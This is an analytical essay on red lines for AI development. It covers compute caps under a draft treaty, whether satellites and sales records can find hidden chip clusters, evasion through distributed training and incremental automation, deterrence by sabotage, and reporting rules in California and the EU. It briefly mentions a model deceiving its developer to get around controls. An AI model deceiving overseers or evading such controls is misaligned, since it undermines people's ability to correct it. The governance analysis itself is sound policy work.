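A secret run on 16 chips would leave years to respond if anyone could find the chips, but one on 100,000 chips would be over before anyone could respond. Under the draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which inspectors may still need another day to get in. In those six days, 100,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the ceiling. The useful trigger is therefore the existence of a large unmonitored cluster, which outsiders may notice during construction.

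However, passing the ceiling is not yet a disaster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-4 threatened nobody's survival. Suppose the danger began at 10^27 operations. The rival state in the earlier example needed 80 days to spot newly installed chips, decide and act. If a cluster of 100,000 chips began training as soon as it was installed, the state would have more than 200 days to spare. A cluster of a million chips would finish in 29 days, long before the state could stop it.

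### How well outsiders can find hidden chips

Satellites are a rival's best tool for finding datacentres because they need nobody's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find datacentres above about 10 megawatts, the power demand of 10,000 H100s. These sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same sort of chillers as a supermarket.

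The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small study, in which a computer program recognised every datacentre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the same amount of computing also needs less power each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold annually. If that continues for five years, a site just below the 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection could do the work of roughly 100,000 H100s.

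Electricity records are a separate way to look for large datacentres. A datacentre draws power steadily day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. The world also already has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to see the records, and the owner could generate its own power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which is less than the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

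Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do, but they often identify the owner without giving a location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large datacentres, checked against permits and satellite images, accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it matches the size of the cluster that beat the rival state in the example. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

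New chips are much easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the specialised memory. If governments tracked every chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began. As a last resort, they could stop production.

Inspectors can settle most doubts about a suspected site, because a datacentre is obvious from the inside, but they first need to know where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find datacentres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy an underwater site would be to detect, or established that one could be large enough to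 train a frontier model.

Firmware, the software built into a chip, could eventually reveal the chip's location, and other devices might show whether it was training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions of these tools secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In the meantime, inspectors could connect chips with slow cables to hinder training, which with current methods needs far more traffic between chips than running a model does. This works only on chips the inspectors have already found.

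Outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 chips if the owners do not hide them. If owners do hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below either figure, so below a few thousand chips the treaty would depend on sales records, informers and governments willing to search their own territory. The drafters' own estimate for registering the smallest clusters is two years, although Article V allows 120 days. Earlier negotiators sometimes based limits on what they could detect. The 1963 test ban, for example, left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

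### Ways around the line

Better algorithms are the most serious problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and 16 chips could train it in about three weeks. At the fastest rate, the same chips could train it in a month after one year. The safety margin shrinks equally quickly. If 10^27 operations were dangerous today, 10^24 would be dangerous in a little over six years at the slowest rate and in 20 months at the fastest.

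Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty's technical body could lower the limits, and that its director could do so immediately for 30 days in an emergency. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban the limits would eventually have to cover home computers. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could interview them and monitor where they work. It would be much harder to stop a few people from working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

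Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. Rahman's model suggests that clusters below the 16-chip limit could together exceed the treaty's training ceiling. Rahman recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and the draft's definition of a cluster now does both. Barnett adds that governments could lower the limit further, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or assign intelligence agencies to the search, though a competent adversary might evade the providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. This trigger would then lose its main advantage over the others.

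A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. The draft limits further training of old models but lets people run them as much as they like. Barnett replies that if getting dangerous results after training takes a great deal of computing power, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

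That reply is less convincing for AI research, where the models in use today may already be a problem. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By October 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful successor. If today's best models meet that description, the treaty would have to control how people use them, which is the harder task it was meant to avoid.

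The last objection is that a low line would stop much harmless work. Most models trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations have hurt nobody, yet their developers would have broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean forgoing useful abilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They would exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to accept them.

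Barnett offers a less demanding first step. Governments could start tracking chips and keep chip production concentrated in a few places, without banning anything yet. This would preserve their ability to draw a line later.

### The comparison with uranium

Nuclear agreements already limit the means of making a weapon before a weapon exists. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Limits on how far a country enriches its uranium, and how much it keeps, lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors then have a better chance of raising the alarm while other countries can still act.

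Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, defining breakout time as the period between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success. Moving chips into declared sites makes them easier to watch and disable, and a cap on chip production would stop a country from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty. The draft also borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities using cameras, sensors and seals.

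The comparison between computing power and enriched uranium is weakest on where to set the threshold. Physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many operations would produce superintelligence. The computing power needed for a given AI capability also falls threefold every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and ship it abroad, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy.

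AI breakout could also be very fast, because the treaty leaves the chips in place and 100,000 of them can exceed the treaty's ceiling in seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter breakout time and rely on monitoring to make up for it.

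Limits on enrichment also have not settled when states will attack. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, and the United States left that agreement in 2018. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States did too, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow.

### Europe's threshold

The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. California's Senate Bill 53 applies at 10^26 operations and, as Rahman summarises it, requires transparency and incident reports. Passing either threshold does not in itself halt training or release.

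A crude measure is acceptable in the European rule because its mistakes do little harm. If a harmless model passes 10^25, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, which may show that the model is harmless. Under the draft treaty, the same model would be illegal before anyone could test it. If its developer carried on in secret, another country could eventually bomb the datacentre.

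## Exact thresholds, deliberate ambiguity and who declares a line crossed

A limit of 10^24 operations is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. "Fully automated AI research" is much closer to what people fear, but two honest inspectors in the same laboratory could disagree about whether it had begun. The other triggers have the same problem to varying degrees, because people fear an outcome but have to write rules about things they can check.

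### What 25 AI researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues raised this problem in interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments", and asked whether automated research needed one.

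Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split over whether red lines were a good response. The interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each opinion is. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

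The main objection was what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. For example, participants suggested milestones such as an AI system completing tasks that take a person 40 hours, or writing 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Anyone can test for these, but they measure only the ability to carry out research. Fifteen participants distinguished this from having good ideas for research, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder. A regulator who relied on these milestones might halt a laboratory that still depended on people for every idea.

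Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One thought verification would be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line would be drawn too early, stopping useful work, or too late to be useful. A researcher at a frontier company expected today's thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might cross them without much happening. The best defence of red lines came from a former frontier researcher, who called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Companies will find it hard to argue their way out of a crude rule that everyone can check.

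Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. The most common proposals were that companies report how far they have automated their research and reveal more about the models they use internally. Reporting avoids the need to choose a number in advance, but someone still has to decide when the reports are bad enough to act on.

### Crossing a line in small steps

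One participant thought self-improvement was much more gradual than people assumed when they imagined it as something that "one day somebody will try". In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis uses the term "salami slicing" for the strategic version of this, in which no single step justifies a response.

Suppose a rule bans AI research done without people, and a laboratory changes how it works every three months. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the people would still need time for theirs:

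*maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work people still do*

| Month | How the laboratory works (invented example) | Work people still do | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI writes the code for experiments | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | AI also runs the experiments | 40% | 2.5 |
| 6 | AI also analyses the results | 20% | 5 |
| 9 | AI proposes experiments, and people approve each one | 10% | 10 |
| 12 | People approve a weekly batch | 5% | 20 |
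| 15 | People read a monthly summary and can object | 2% | 50 |

The laboratory never breaks the rule, because people always do some of the work. Its last two changes reduce their share by only eight percentage points, but they raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 50 times. The last change is little more than a new meeting schedule. A shortage of chips would keep the real speed-ups well below these maximums.

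A rival that compared each row with the one before would never see more than a 2.5-fold change. Comparing every row with month 0 would reveal a 25-fold change by the end, and a fixed baseline solves the same problem for weapons uplift. Governments could then agree on a number, such as requiring people to do at least 10% of the work, though it would be arbitrary, as a speed limit is.

Measuring it from outside would be much harder. An outsider whose estimates were as uncertain as METR's estimates for Anthropic could not reliably tell adjacent rows of the table apart.

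In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so no single moment gives one country absolute power. He finds this reassuring because it should make leaders less tempted to attack. But gradual progress can still be fast. In month 15, a rival whose information was six months old would think the laboratory could move at most ten times as fast as people working alone, when the true limit was 50 times.

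### Whether a threat can be vague

Abecassis gives further reasons why a narrow line around dangerous research would not work. A model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so the line would include ordinary commercial products. Even developers cannot fully predict a new model's abilities or how much they will improve after testing, and a foreign government would have to track both through spies. He considers MAIM's main flaw to be its lack of clear lines that a rival can monitor.

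Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a precise line is only one way to deter, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. Talks between governments could make a vague line clearer over time, and if talks failed, early and limited sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

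Ambiguity has an advantage against small steps. Suppose the rival in the example will sabotage the laboratory at one of its five changes. If the rival announces that it will act at month 12, the first three changes carry no risk, and the laboratory will make them. If the rival keeps the date secret and all five are equally likely, the first change carries a 20% risk of sabotage, the second 25% if the first did not trigger it, and the third 33% if neither of the first two did. A laboratory that would lose six times as much from sabotage as it gains from a change would not make even the first.

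But a laboratory that would lose only three times as much would think the first two changes worth the risk, and would face a 40% chance of sabotage by the second. With an announced line, it would have stopped at month 9 and nobody would have attacked it. Secrecy therefore restrains cautious projects more and leads to more attacks on bold ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja's examples are also easier cases than AI. A country gives up little by not attacking the American grid, so it can stay far from an unclear line, whereas an AI company profits from each step towards one. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court eventually decides what was reasonable, and no court has that authority over the United States and China.

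Sabotage is also a poor way to communicate a threshold, because a laboratory that blames a failed training run on a software bug, or on the wrong country, learns nothing about where the line is. MAIM may still deter in general even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja say.

### Threatening a rival to gain inspections

Abecassis's charge of circularity is harder to answer. A state would make threats to win inspections, but it would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threats. The one solution he sees is to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as ordinary datacentres. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

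Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with espionage and accept inspections later under pressure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right, but a policy of sabotage makes each mistake about a rival's progress more dangerous.

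A state could avoid this circularity by making the refusal of inspections the trigger, since it can see a refusal without inspecting anything. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they write that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions by hardening its project and rejecting demands for transparency. But a government may refuse for other reasons, such as protecting military secrets. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because Iraq had not cooperated fully with weapons inspectors, and afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

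### RAND's objections

On 13 March 2025, the month the MAIM proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. They argued that a state would lose essentially the same thing by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the state little reason to stop. If sabotage works 70% of the time, a state that races has a 30% chance of keeping its programme, while one that stops has none.

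Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should threaten to act only against especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods would keep the rest of its AI, so it would have something to lose. This is a good answer if the state can tell where a recursion begins, but the laboratory in the table might not know.

Rehman and colleagues also feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence does not need an exact line, but this objection still holds because AI research involves more uncertainty than Taiwan does. Both sides would recognise an invasion of Taiwan, and only the American response is uncertain. In AI research, a state may not know where its rival's line is or how close the rival thinks the state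 is to crossing it.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed strategies that do not depend on such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would also rely on resilience. Nobody would then have to declare a line crossed, but a state that saw a rival pulling dangerously ahead would have given up its most forceful remedy.

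### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries often state how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for igniting the atmosphere was also a risk threshold.

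A capability threshold doesn't specify how likely harm is. A company could therefore set one threshold for hacking and another for biology without noticing that it was accepting ten times as much risk from one as from the other. Risk thresholds let the company compare the two risks directly. If it sets them in advance, it will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has reached is acceptable.

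In an example with invented numbers, a regulator rules that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills many people. The added risk is roughly:

*attempts per year × share of attackers who get past the safeguards × added chance of success*

If 20 people a year attempt an attack and one in ten gets past the safeguards, two people a year get the model's full help. The capability threshold is then an increase of 0.005 percentage points in each person's chance of success. If 200 people try, the threshold is ten times lower. Nobody knows how many would try, and a trial like the one with 153 novices could not detect so small an increase.

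Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company that wants to proceed has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think computing power should be only a first filter for models that need scrutiny, which is how the European Union uses it. MIRI's draft treaty instead bans training above a set amount of computing power.

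### Who gets to decide

Any criterion less mechanical than a count of chips leaves room for judgement, so the choice of judge matters.

| Who declares the crossing | Main source of information | Likely bias | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and records | Towards declaring late, because stopping is costly | Pause the work at once |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer shows it | Towards keeping the developer's cooperation | Publish its findings |
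| Regulator | Developers' reports and its own tests | Depends on political pressure | Order a halt within its own country |
| Treaty parties | Inspections | Towards protecting allies and suspecting opponents | Impose sanctions, then use force |
| Rival state | Spies and public data | Towards declaring early, because it gains if the project stops | Sabotage or attack |

Anthropic declared its own threshold met in November 2026, almost three months after privately calling this plausible. METR could publish an estimate but not make the declaration. The Commerce Department acted much faster in June, when it ordered two Anthropic models withdrawn, but it gave the company no details of its concern. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty lets any member attack on credible evidence without the others' approval, so a declaration by "the treaty parties" could come from a single rival.

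A rival that wrongly declares a line crossed may start a war, whereas a developer that does so delays a product. The rival therefore needs much stronger evidence than the developer, but it usually has much weaker evidence. A regulator that can compel disclosure is better placed than either to decide, provided it learns of the crossing in time, because it can see more than a rival and has less to lose from a halt than the developer.

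### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets large developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
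|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate public authority |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
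| Risk assessments of a new model | By the time of release | The public |
| A material change to its framework, with reasons | 30 days | The public |

Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself trigger any of these deadlines. A critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under that exception.

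A developer that automated its research the day after filing its quarterly summary could wait three months before telling the state. If automation made its research ten times faster, it would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. The developer may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, although it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

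The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a computing-power threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act does not give a number of days.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout development, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model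 designing its successor "without human input". If a law used those words, the laboratory in the table could reach month 15 without meeting the definition, because people still read the monthly summaries.

None of this is law yet. California's two new laws on AI auditors create a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and, from 2029, a compulsory register, but they don't require any developer to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). California bills usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028 unless lawmakers treated it as urgent. By then, according to one extrapolation, Anthropic could be close to fully automating its research.

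### When a company moves its own line

The changes companies have made to their thresholds deserve different judgements. Anthropic clarified a threshold when it reworded its test of research speed. But it removed its threshold for autonomous replication, and it weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold when it gave up its promise to pause.

Companies must be able to revise their thresholds, because a company that could never correct a badly worded one would end up ignoring it. As one researcher argued in the interviews, fixed lines are too rigid for a technology that changes this fast. But the main reason to set a threshold in advance is to limit what a company can justify to itself later, and that protection is lost if the company can loosen the threshold whenever a model approaches it.

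California's 30-day rule requires companies to disclose changes but doesn't prevent them. As the law is worded, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. To remove much of the suspicion that it loosened a threshold to release a particular model, a company could apply looser thresholds only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change, while applying tighter ones immediately.

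Foreign governments cannot rely on a company's thresholds as red lines while the company is free to change them. A government that had planned its response around Anthropic's original replication threshold would now be waiting for an announcement that the company's policy no longer calls for.
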